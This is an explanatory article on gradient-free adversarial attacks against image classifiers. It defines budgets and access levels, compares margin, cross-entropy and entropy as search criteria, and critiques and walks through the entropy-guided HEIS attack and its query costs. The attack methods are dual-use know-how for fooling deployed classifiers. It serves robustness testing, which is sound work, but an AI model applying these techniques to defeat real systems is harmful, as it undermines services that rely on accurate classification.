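# Adversarial examples without gradients: entropy-guided and sampling-based attacks on image classifiers

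## What an attack may see and what it may change

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) mislabel it. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda by about one grey level per pixel. A network labelled the original "panda" with 57% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99%.

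People look for such images because real attackers might, and because ordinary testing misses rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attacks search for failures deliberately. Most use calculus to compute how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, then change the pixels accordingly. Others use only the classifier's outputs. The attacker submits randomly altered copies of the image, scores each output by some criterion and keeps the best copy. *Attacking Neural Networks with High Entropy Input Sampling* (DeRidder, 2022), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, proposed a search of this kind called High Entropy Input Sampling (HEIS). Its criterion is predicted-class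 entropy, a measure of how uncertain the classifier's prediction is.

A success rate for any of these attacks means little unless we know how much the attacker may change the image and how much of the classifier the attacker may see.

### A classifier and its loss

Take a photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns this list into ten raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, written z. The softmax function then converts them into ten positive numbers that sum to one:

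pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the largest p. Suppose the logits are 4.0 for ship, 2.5 for airplane, 1.0 for truck and 0 for each of the other seven classes. Softmax gives ship 71%, airplane 16%, truck 4% and the rest about 1% each. People usually call these values probabilities, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that a classifier's scores very often are not probabilities, so a score of 71% does not mean that the network is right about such images 71% of the time.

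The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true class y:

L = −ln p_y

For the ship photograph, the loss is −ln 0.71, or 0.34. It would be zero if the network gave "ship" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over many images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes one image to raise its loss. If a faint change to the photograph lowered the ship logit to 2.8 and raised the airplane logit to 3.3, the network would give airplane a probability of 51% and ship 31%. The loss would rise to 1.18, and the altered photograph would be an adversarial example.

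### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could replace the ship with a photograph of an airplane, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. So testers set a perturbation budget, ε, and accept only images whose distance from the original is at most ε. Distance usually means one of the p-norms. For a list of changes v, one number per pixel value, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

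‖v‖ₚ = (Σ |vᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows towards infinity, the largest change dominates the others, so the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. L0 counts the changes, whatever their size. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, and a pixel counts once if any of its three colours differs.

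The norms disagree a good deal about which changes are small. Here are two ways to alter the ship, measured on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1:

| Norm | Every value moves by 8 grey levels | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 (pixels) | 1,024 | 1 |

The two perturbations are practically the same size under L2, but the second is 32 times larger under L∞ and 32 times smaller under L1. A budget therefore cannot be interpreted without its norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms closely matches human perception. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms because they set an exact limit, and because a model that fails within that limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

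Most work on gradient-free search uses L∞, where confusion usually comes from the pixel scale. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most papers divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1. Multiplying ε by 255 converts it to grey levels. The common CIFAR-10 test uses ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, which allows a change of up to 8 levels in either direction, so a pixel value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. A budget of ε = 0.2 allows a change of up to 51 levels, so the same value may end anywhere from 49 to 151.

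DeRidder defines ε as a fraction of the pixel range and tests values from 0.031 to 1.0. The CIFAR-10 result in his abstract uses 0.2. Results at the top of that range are not informative about robustness, because an attacker can turn any image a uniform mid-grey at ε = 0.5 and replace it with any other image at 1.0.

Some papers measure ε on yet another scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 for the panda, which they say equals the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixels to its own scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step is 0.004. They also report a CIFAR-10 result at ε = 0.1, but they had rescaled those images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is not a tenth of the pixel range. Comparing two values of ε therefore requires checking how the images were preprocessed.

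### Two attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the attack behind the panda. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where x is the image, y its true class and ∇ₓ L the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker runs the image through the network once to get the loss and once backwards to get the gradient. A positive derivative means that a brighter value would raise the loss, and a negative one means that a darker value would. FGSM throws away the size of each derivative, keeps its sign and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Values that leave the valid pixel range go back to its edge. (DeRidder's background chapter has FGSM minimising the loss. That describes the variant in which the attacker picks a wrong class and descends the loss for that class.)

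Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small steps add up. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For the ship, n is 3,072. With ε = 8/255 and weights that all have size 0.01, the total rises by 0.96, enough to matter when logits differ by one or two. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the total by only about 0.017, because most of its changes cancel out. That is smaller by a factor of 55, the square root of 3,072. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation gives a reasonable idea of how much an attacker loses by guessing directions, and of how much a random search relies on selecting good candidates.

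Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for L∞ budgets:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker usually begins at a random point within the budget. Each step computes a new gradient at the current image xᵗ and moves every value by a step size α, which is smaller than ε. The projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. If α is 2 grey levels and ε is 8, a value that starts at 100 and rises at every step reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, and projection returns it to 108. FGSM uses a single gradient, which in effect assumes that the loss keeps rising in the same direction across the whole budget, while PGD can change direction when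 the gradient changes. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack restricted to gradients of the loss will do significantly better than PGD. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with PGD for L∞ and advise against using FGSM as the only test.

### How much the attacker sees

Both formulas need the inside of the network. Attackers often have less, and it is useful to separate four levels of access.

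| The attacker has | What this permits | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | Gradient attacks | White box |
| A score for each class | Score-based attacks | Black box, soft-label, gray box |
| The top label only | Label-only attacks | Black box, hard-label, decision-based |
| No queries to the target | Examples made on another model | Transfer-based, black box |

Real services differ in how much they reveal to an attacker. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that Clarifai's nudity detector returned a probability, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for some top classes only, and Google Photos showed labels with no scores. The paper also measured how many more queries an attack needs when it has less information, where a query is one image passed through the classifier. With an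 L∞ budget of 0.05 on ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, the paper's attack needed a median of 11,650 queries per image with access to class probabilities and 2.8 million with access to only the top label. Clarifai then charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries. At $2.40, the first attack costs under $30 an image and the second about $6,700. Many tests therefore include a query budget, which limits the number of queries per image.

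Papers use the names in the right-hand column differently. For Ilyas and colleagues, "black box" means that the attacker can query the model and see the probability of every class. Carlini and colleagues use it for any attacker who doesn't know the model's internals, whether or not the attacker sees scores. Li and colleagues observe that the meaning of "gray box" depends on the problem. DeRidder introduces HEIS as a black-box attack, but in his results "gray box" marks tests on the model that HEIS queried, and "black box" marks tests on other models. His black-box figures are therefore not comparable to black-box figures in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, where the attacker queries the model under attack.

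Plainer names avoid this. A same-model test runs the adversarial examples on the model that the attacker queried to make them. A transfer test runs them on a different model. Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often mislabel the same adversarial example. Transfer is usually the weaker attack, though. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against attackers with full access and 64% against transferred examples. The terms "score-based" and "label-only" are clear enough already, and the division has lasted. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorted attacks by whether they use gradients, scores, a substitute model or only the final decision. *Mitigating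 Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still divides query attacks into score-based and decision-based ones.

### What counts as a success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong label, so the ship may become an airplane, a truck or a frog. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class beforehand and succeeds only if the classifier picks it. Targeted attacks are harder, so their query counts and success rates are not directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks. The figures above from Ilyas and colleagues are for targeted attacks, while HEIS is untargeted.

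Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. The two can differ widely even for models built to resist attacks. Among the CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2021 in *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, one has a clean accuracy of 91.1% and a robust accuracy of 65.9%, and another has 87.1% and 44.0%.

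Papers differ on whether an attack's success rate counts images that the model misclassified before the attack, so reported rates may not be comparable. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 450 after it. Its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack's success rate is 50% if only the 900 initially correct images count, and 55% if all 1,000 do.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack, although people often quote it as a property of the model. A stronger attack may exist within the same budget, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

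### Why a tester would give up gradients

An attacker who has gradients should normally use them, because they carry so much information. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that optimise a loss by its gradient "by far the most powerful". They also point out that a model that withstands attackers with full access will withstand those with less, but that the reverse does not hold. There are still good reasons to search without gradients.

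The most obvious reason to attack a classifier without gradients is lack of access to the model. Someone testing a commercial service sees only what the service returns, perhaps a few scores or a single label.

In other cases the tester has the whole model but no usable derivative, because the classifier contains a step that is not differentiable or units so saturated that the derivative is practically zero. Brendel and colleagues list both among the easy ways to stop a gradient attack. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, but a search that only compares outputs can still run.

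A tester may also have access to a model's gradients but not trust them. Some defences cause gradient masking, in which the gradients do not help find adversarial examples even though such examples exist near the input. Carlini and colleagues consider checking for gradient masking the most important reason to run a gradient-free attack.

Scores can also mislead an attacker. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the top label unchanged but alters the probabilities returned with it, so that a score-based search accepts steps it should reject. This would not affect an attack that uses only the label.

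## Choosing what to measure: entropy, margin or label

A search without gradients compares altered copies of the image, called candidates, and needs a criterion for ranking them. It can use the true class's probability, cross-entropy, margin, predicted-class entropy (as HEIS does) or only the top label. These criteria require different outputs from the classifier, and they sometimes give different answers about which candidate is closer to a wrong label.

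### What each criterion needs

The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

M = z_y − max zᵢ (over all i ≠ y)

The ship photograph, with logits of 4.0 for ship and 2.5 for airplane, has a margin of 1.5. The altered copy, with 2.8 and 3.3, has a margin of −0.5. Many papers reverse the sign, so that a higher value is better for the attacker.

Predicted-class entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

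H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C classes are equally probable. With ten classes, the maximum is 2.303. The ship photograph has an entropy of 1.05, and the altered copy has an entropy of 1.38.

| Criterion | Output it needs | Needs a reference label? | Better for the attacker | When it shows a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
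| True-class probability, p_y | Score of the true class | Yes | Lower | Always wrong below 1/C, never above 1/2 |
| Cross-entropy, −ln p_y | Score of the true class | Yes | Higher | Always wrong above ln C, never below ln 2 |
| Margin, M | Scores of the true class and its strongest rival | Yes | Lower | Exactly when M is negative |
| Entropy, H | Scores of all classes | No | Higher | At no value |
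| Top label | Label only | Yes | Any other label | Exactly when the label differs |

Cross-entropy, −ln p_y, rises whenever the true-class probability p_y falls, so the two measures always rank candidates the same way. A search that only compares single outputs can use either. Neither reliably shows whether the attack has succeeded. For example, the altered ship's loss of 1.18 lies between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 10 (2.30), where the predicted label may be right or wrong.

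The margin does show it. An attacker can also compute it from probabilities, since the normalising term in the softmax cancels and ln p_y − ln pᵢ equals z_y − zᵢ. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe the usual score-based search in these terms: generate a new candidate, keep it if its margin is lower, and stop when the margin becomes negative or the query budget runs out. Their reference label is typically the classifier's own prediction for the original image, so the attacker doesn't need anyone to label the image. This takes away much of the apparent advantage of entropy, which needs no reference label at all. (If the original prediction was wrong, of course, changing it may correct the classifier.)

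Fu and colleagues also propose a defence that changes the gap between the top two scores but not the label. The attacker then sees a false margin, but its sign is still correct and shows whether the image is misclassified, which entropy cannot show because it has no such sign.

The top label is the hardest output for a defender to hide, but it is the least useful for ranking candidate images. Every candidate still classified as "ship" scores the same, whether the network gave ship 99% or 31%. Label-only attacks usually avoid this problem by starting from an image that the classifier already mislabels and ranking candidates by their distance from the original image.

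An attacker needs more of the classifier's output to compute entropy than to compute the margin or read the label. If a service returned only the ship and airplane probabilities, 71% and 16%, an attacker could compute the margin exactly, but the entropy H could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 1.06, depending on how the remaining 13% is divided among the other eight classes.

HEIS is a score-based attack, although DeRidder presents it as decision-based and writes that entropy measures the model's confidence without access to its logits or confidence scores. The entropy formula takes the class probabilities as input, and his results list them for all ten classes. An attacker who sees only labels could instead classify ten noisy copies of each candidate image and compute the entropy of the label counts. But if the classifier is confident about the image, all ten copies get the same label, so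 every candidate scores zero and the search can't rank them.

### Which changes raise entropy

Derivatives are useful here even though the search never computes one, because they show which changes in the classifier's output a criterion rewards.

The derivation starts with the softmax. If the logit of class i rises slightly, its own probability rises and every other probability falls. *Maximum Entropy Regularization and Chinese Text Recognition* (2020) gives the two cases separately, and they combine into

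∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. By the product rule, a small change in pⱼ changes pⱼ ln pⱼ by (ln pⱼ + 1) times as much. Therefore

∂H/∂zᵢ = −Σⱼ pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ)(ln pⱼ + 1)

Separating the two terms in the first bracket gives

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ(ln pⱼ + 1)

The probabilities add up to 1 and Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ is −H, so the last sum equals 1 − H. The ones cancel, and what remains is

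∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

*STARE* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives the same result and calls −ln pᵢ the surprisal of outcome i. Entropy is the average surprisal. Raising a class's logit therefore raises entropy if the class is more surprising than average, meaning its probability is below e^(−H), and lowers entropy if the class is less surprising. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, describe the derivative as "the weighted deviation from the mean". For the ship photograph, e^(−H) is 0.35 and only ship has a higher probability, so entropy rises if the ship logit falls or if any of the other nine rises.

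The derivatives of the other criteria are simpler. For cross-entropy, the derivative is p_y − 1 for the true class and pᵢ for each wrong class. For the margin with its sign reversed, it is −1 for the true class, 1 for the strongest rival and 0 for the rest. These are the values for the ship photograph:

| Attacker's objective | Ship | Airplane | Truck | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
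| Raise cross-entropy | −0.29 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Raise entropy | −0.51 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.043 |
| Lower the margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three objectives reward lowering the ship logit, but they differ in which other logits they reward raising. Lowering the margin puts all the positive weight on airplane, the class most likely to overtake ship. Cross-entropy puts 56% of its positive weight on airplane, and entropy only 25%. Most of entropy's positive weight, 59%, goes to the seven classes to which the network gives about 1% probability each. A perturbation that makes the ship look slightly more like a frog, a deer and a horse can therefore score well on entropy without bringing any of those classes close to overtaking ship.

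Experiments with gradient attacks suggest that this spreading weakens the attack. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran PGD for 100 steps with different losses on 29 of the most robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. On all ten CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was lower with the logit margin than with cross-entropy, usually by about two percentage points and in one case by more than five (69.52% compared with 74.96%). They explain that cross-entropy raises all the wrong classes at once, which makes it harder to concentrate the attack on one direction. On ImageNet, cross-entropy was slightly better on three of the eleven models. The best loss on all 29 models was a margin between probabilities, p_y minus the highest other probability. It has the same sign as the logit margin, but its derivative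 also depends on the remaining classes.

So spreading the weight a little may help. Xie and colleagues did not test entropy, which spreads its weight further than cross-entropy does in the ship example, and the choice of criterion may affect a random search differently from PGD. Their results are still a reason to expect entropy to guide a search less efficiently than the margin.

### Near-certain predictions

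The derivative of entropy approaches zero as a prediction becomes certain. For the leading class, ln p and H both approach zero. For every other class, pᵢ and pᵢ ln pᵢ both approach zero.

With two classes, the derivative for the true class simplifies to −p_y(1 − p_y)M, so the criteria are easy to compare at different margins. The last three columns give the size of each criterion's derivative with respect to the true class's logit.

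| Margin | p_y | H | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.365 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.040 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 1 |

When the classifier is confident, entropy is about M times as sensitive as cross-entropy, but both sensitivities become tiny while the derivative of the margin stays at 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found the same weakness in targeted attacks, where cross-entropy stops increasing the target's lead once that lead reaches a certain size.

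How much the choice between cross-entropy and margin matters depends on how the attack handles small gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose designers had tested it with PGD at ε = 0.1. The designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin. The difference is usually a few percentage points, but it was larger here because their implementation left out the sign operation and used the raw gradient, whose size can vary by several orders of magnitude for cross-entropy. Standard PGD keeps only the sign of each derivative, so a small gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero.

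A search that ranks candidates needs only the order of the values, so an entropy of 0.0006 ranks above 0.0005 just as 1.2 ranks above 1.1. If the output has too few digits, this order can be lost. A service that reports percentages to one decimal place returns 100.0% for margins of both 10 and 12, so no criterion computed from those scores can separate the two candidates. With full 32-bit outputs, entropy has a small advantage over cross-entropy. Once the margin in a two-class problem passes about 17, the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy computed from it to exactly 0, but the rival class's tiny probability stays above 0 and still contributes to H.

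### High entropy with the right label

Entropy (H) measures how uncertain a prediction is, and an uncertain prediction can be correct. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of the nine wrong classes about 0.099. The label is right, although H is 2.302, almost the ten-class maximum of 2.303. If a two-class network gives the true class 0.45 and the wrong class 0.55, the label is wrong, although H is only 0.688. This is far lower than in the first case and slightly below the two-class maximum of 0.693.

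No threshold on H can fix this, because any value of H that occurs with a wrong label could also occur with a right one. H depends on the probabilities but not on which class has which. If the two-class network had given the true class 0.55 and the wrong class 0.45, H would again have been 0.688, but the label would have been right.

Pereyra and colleagues trained a network to be less confident without making more mistakes. They added a term to the loss that penalises low entropy, and the network's probabilities on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became visibly less extreme. Its test error was 1.17%, compared with 1.28% for the same network trained with dropout, a standard technique against overfitting.

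With two classes, maximising entropy leads to the decision boundary and no further. The derivative −p_y(1 − p_y)M is negative while the predicted label is correct, so lowering the true class's logit raises entropy. The derivative is zero at the boundary, where M = 0. Beyond the boundary, M is negative and the derivative is positive, so raising the true class's logit raises entropy. A search that gets very close to the boundary may stop on either side of it.

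A related problem arises in test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts itself to new images without labels, often by lowering the entropy of its predictions. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in a substantial share of the model's mistakes on corrupted images, the true class was only slightly behind the top one. Lowering entropy in these cases suppresses the true class further. An attacker who keeps raising entropy after obtaining a wrong label does the opposite, and may make the true class the top prediction again.

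With more than two classes, entropy has its maximum where all the classes tie, and a search can move towards that point without getting any closer to a wrong label. Here are four possible outputs for an image whose true class comes first:

| Output | H | Logit margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | 0.68 | 0.92 | Right |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.82 | 1.54 | Right |
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.13 | Right |
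| (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) | 0.79 | −0.77 | Wrong |

The second output has higher entropy than the first, but it also has a larger margin, because some probability has moved from the most likely wrong class to the least likely one. The true-class probability is the same in both. The third output has the highest entropy of the four but is still classified correctly. An entropy-guided search that had already found the fourth output, a successful adversarial example, would replace it with the third.

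Entropy also doesn't favour the rival once the two leading classes are nearly level. If the leaders have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.48 and three other classes have 0.01 each, H is 0.84 and the threshold e^(−H) is 0.43. Both leaders are above it, so entropy rises if either of them falls. At an exact tie their derivatives are equal, and a small shift from one to the other doesn't raise entropy.

An entropy-guided search keeps a new image if its entropy is higher than before, whatever its label. It still finds wrong labels, because changing the pixels changes all the logits at once and a random step can land well past the boundary. In one of DeRidder's examples, at ε = 0.031, the network's answer changed from airplane, with 99.4% probability, to the wrong label, bird, with 82.8%. By the probabilities he lists, entropy rose from 0.04 to 0.76, only a third of the maximum.

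A search guided by entropy needs a separate stopping rule. It should check the top label of each candidate and stop at the first misclassified one, or at least save it. If the search queries the classifier on the candidate itself, this check needs no extra queries, because the probabilities used to compute H also give the label. The published version of HEIS runs for a fixed number of steps without checking, so it can pass through an adversarial example and return an image that the classifier labels correctly. An attacker who wants only a wrong label, and who has the scores and a reference label, would do better to rank candidates by the margin, which also provides the stopping rule.

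### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes its probabilities but not its labels, so the set of adversarial examples stays the same. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and an entropy of 0.83. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give 87%, 12% and 2% and an entropy of 0.44. As the multiplier grows, entropy approaches zero for any image whose top logits are not exactly tied. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that beyond a certain confidence, an image gets practically the same score as one ten times as far from the decision boundary.

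An entropy of 0.8 on one network therefore can't be compared with 0.8 on another, even for the same image. The scale can also change which candidate the attack selects. Suppose candidate A has logits of (4, 3.8, 0) and candidate B has (1, 0, 0), with the true class first.

| | H of A | H of B | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Logits times 5 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1 | 5 |

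Entropy ranks B first on the original scale and A first after the logits are multiplied by five. The margin and cross-entropy both rank A first each time, but cross-entropy's order can also change with the scale. For example, if B had logits of (0.5, 0, 0), cross-entropy would rank B first on the original scale and A first after the multiplication. The margin's order is guaranteed to stay the same only if all candidates have the same multiplier, which a defender could prevent by scaling the logits at random for each query.

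The scale of the logits can also determine whether a gradient attack works at all. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of a defended CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.031. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the attack achieved little. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the model's decisions, and PGD estimated its robustness much more accurately. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) avoids the problem by following the gradient of differences between logits instead of the gradient of cross-entropy.

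Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle defeat the margin as well, again because of rounding. Their remedy is to divide the margin by another difference between logits. The result, the Difference of Logits Ratio or DLR, is

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₁ − z₃)

where the maximum again runs over the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. For (2, 1, 0) with the true class first, it is −1/2, and for (4, 2, 0) it is −2/4, the same. Like the margin, it shows success by its sign, which is positive only when the label is wrong. It needs at least three classes.

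They compared the three losses on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. With their improved version of PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the margin and 48.5% for DLR. On individual models, the margin did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. DLR also works as a criterion for a random search, since it needs only three scores and the reference label. Entropy has no similar correction in common use. An attacker with access to the logits could divide them by a fixed number before applying the softmax, but would have to choose that number.

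### Other meanings of entropy

Two other ideas in this literature use the word "entropy" for something different from the spread of a prediction.

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, measure the entropy of the image itself. For each pixel, they discard the colour, sort the grey values within a radius of three pixels into bins and apply the entropy formula to the share in each bin. A patch of clear sky gets a low value and a patch of foliage a high one. They rescale these values to between 0 and 1 and multiply each step of a targeted, iterated FGSM attack by the resulting map. The attack then changes busy regions strongly and smooth regions hardly at all, on the theory that people don't notice changes where there is a lot of detail.

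The gradient still determines the direction of every change in this attack, and image entropy determines only its size. Göpfert and colleagues ran the attack until the network gave the class "slug" a probability above 99%, and by their count it succeeded on all 55 images. At that confidence, with 1,000 classes, the predicted-class entropy H is at most about 0.13, far below its maximum of 6.91. The researchers' claim that people cannot see the changes is based on their own impression of the images, since they had not yet run a study with human observers.

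The other idea is the maximum entropy principle, which Pereyra and colleagues trace to a 1957 paper by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. The principle is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy some given constraints. An attacker can use it to decide how to draw random noise. If the only constraint is that each change lies between −ε and ε, the principle gives the uniform distribution, and if the constraint is a fixed variance, it gives the normal distribution. The attacker makes this choice before any query, and it does not depend on the classifier. In the name High Entropy Input Sampling, "high entropy" refers to the classifier's predictions for the sampled images, not to the images or the noise.

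## Running an entropy-guided search step by step

HEIS is a simple loop guided by entropy. DeRidder gives the procedure in 14 lines of pseudocode, which leave several decisions to anyone who wants to run it.

### The loop

The attacker begins with the original image as the current image and repeats these steps S times:

1. Make P candidates by adding random normal noise, multiplied by a coefficient μₚ, to the current image.
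2. Clip each candidate so that no value differs from the original image by more than ε, then clip it to the valid pixel range.
3. Make N copies of each candidate by adding fresh normal noise, multiplied by a second coefficient μₑ.
4. Pass the copies through the classifier and compute one entropy score per candidate.
5. Make the candidate with the highest score the new current image.

Step 2 always measures distance from the original image, so the result stays within the budget however long the search runs. Clipping each value separately gives an L∞ budget, so the permitted region is a cube, although DeRidder calls it a hyperball bounded by some Lp norm.

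The current image is also one of the candidates, which DeRidder explains in the text but leaves out of the pseudocode. Without this rule, HEIS would have to accept the best new candidate even if every new candidate had lower entropy than the current image, and it would keep adding noise without making progress. In his tests, HEIS often kept the same image for one or more steps, typically after 30 to 50 steps.

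Because it keeps the current image, HEIS is a form of hill climbing, like the usual score-based search. Javeri and colleagues and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), another paper on defending against such attacks, both describe the usual search as trying only one random direction per step. HEIS instead compares several candidates at each step and queries only noisy copies of them.

So HEIS doesn't obtain the label of the image it selects. An attacker who wants to stop at the first adversarial example has to make one more query per step to check the label.

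Random copies also make the scores unreliable. The pseudocode rescores every candidate at each step, including the current image, which may score lower than before and lose to a candidate that is no better. The attacker could save N queries per step by reusing the current image's old score, but an image that once scored high by luck could then block the search for many steps.

### Settings and query cost

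DeRidder used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Steps, S | 100 for CIFAR-10 and for most ImageNet tests |
| Candidates per step, P | 10, since larger values made little difference |
| Noisy copies per candidate, N | Constant, but not stated |
| Candidate noise, μₚ | 0.1 |
| Copy noise, μₑ | 0.1 |
| Budget, ε | 0.031 to 1.0 |

He writes that he held N constant to limit the computation, but the thesis doesn't give the value of N or the mean or variance of the normal noise. The calculations below assume a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, so a coefficient of 0.1 typically changes a pixel by about 25 grey levels.

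The missing N makes the cost of the attack unknown. HEIS needs S × P × N queries per image, or 1,000 × N at these settings. That is 1,000 queries if N is 1, 10,000 if N is 10 and 100,000 if N is 100. At Clarifai's old price of $2.40 per thousand queries, the cost per image could be anywhere from $2.40 to $240. (It is also unclear whether the current image counts as one of the ten candidates. If it is an eleventh, each figure rises by 10%.)

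The targeted score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues uses a median of nearly 12,000 queries, so HEIS uses fewer only if N is 11 or less. Anyone who reproduces HEIS should report N with the result, because an attack that reaches a given success rate with 1,000 queries is very different from one that needs 100,000.

### From N outputs to one score

For each candidate, the classifier returns N lists of probabilities, one per copy. The pseudocode applies an entropy function to all the lists together and stores a single number. The thesis doesn't explain how the N lists are reduced to one number.

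There are two obvious ways to do it. Writing pₖ for the classifier's output on copy k, they are

mean of the entropies = (1/N) Σₖ H(pₖ)

entropy of the mean = H( (1/N) Σₖ pₖ )

The entropy of the mean output is never smaller than the mean of the outputs' entropies, and the gap between them measures how much the outputs disagree. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) compares the same two formulas for the opposite purpose. Before classifying an unfamiliar image, its method makes several altered copies of the image and adjusts the model to lower its entropy on them. A model can make the mean of the entropies very low by predicting confidently but differently for each copy, so *MEMO* minimises the entropy of the mean, which is low only when the predictions are both confident and consistent.

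An attacker wants high entropy, and the choice can change which candidate wins. Suppose a ship photograph has two candidates, with ten copies each:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the ten copies | All ten: ship 60%, cat 40% | Six: ship 98%, cat 2%. Four: ship 2%, cat 98% |
| Mean of the entropies | 0.673 | 0.098 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.673 | 0.675 |
| Copies with a wrong label | 0 | 4 |

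Candidates A and B have almost the same score under the entropy of the mean. Under the mean of the entropies, A scores much higher, even though the classifier labels all of A's copies correctly and mislabels four of B's. The entropy of the mean seems the better choice for an attacker here, because wrong labels among the copies raise the score even when the classifier is confident about them.

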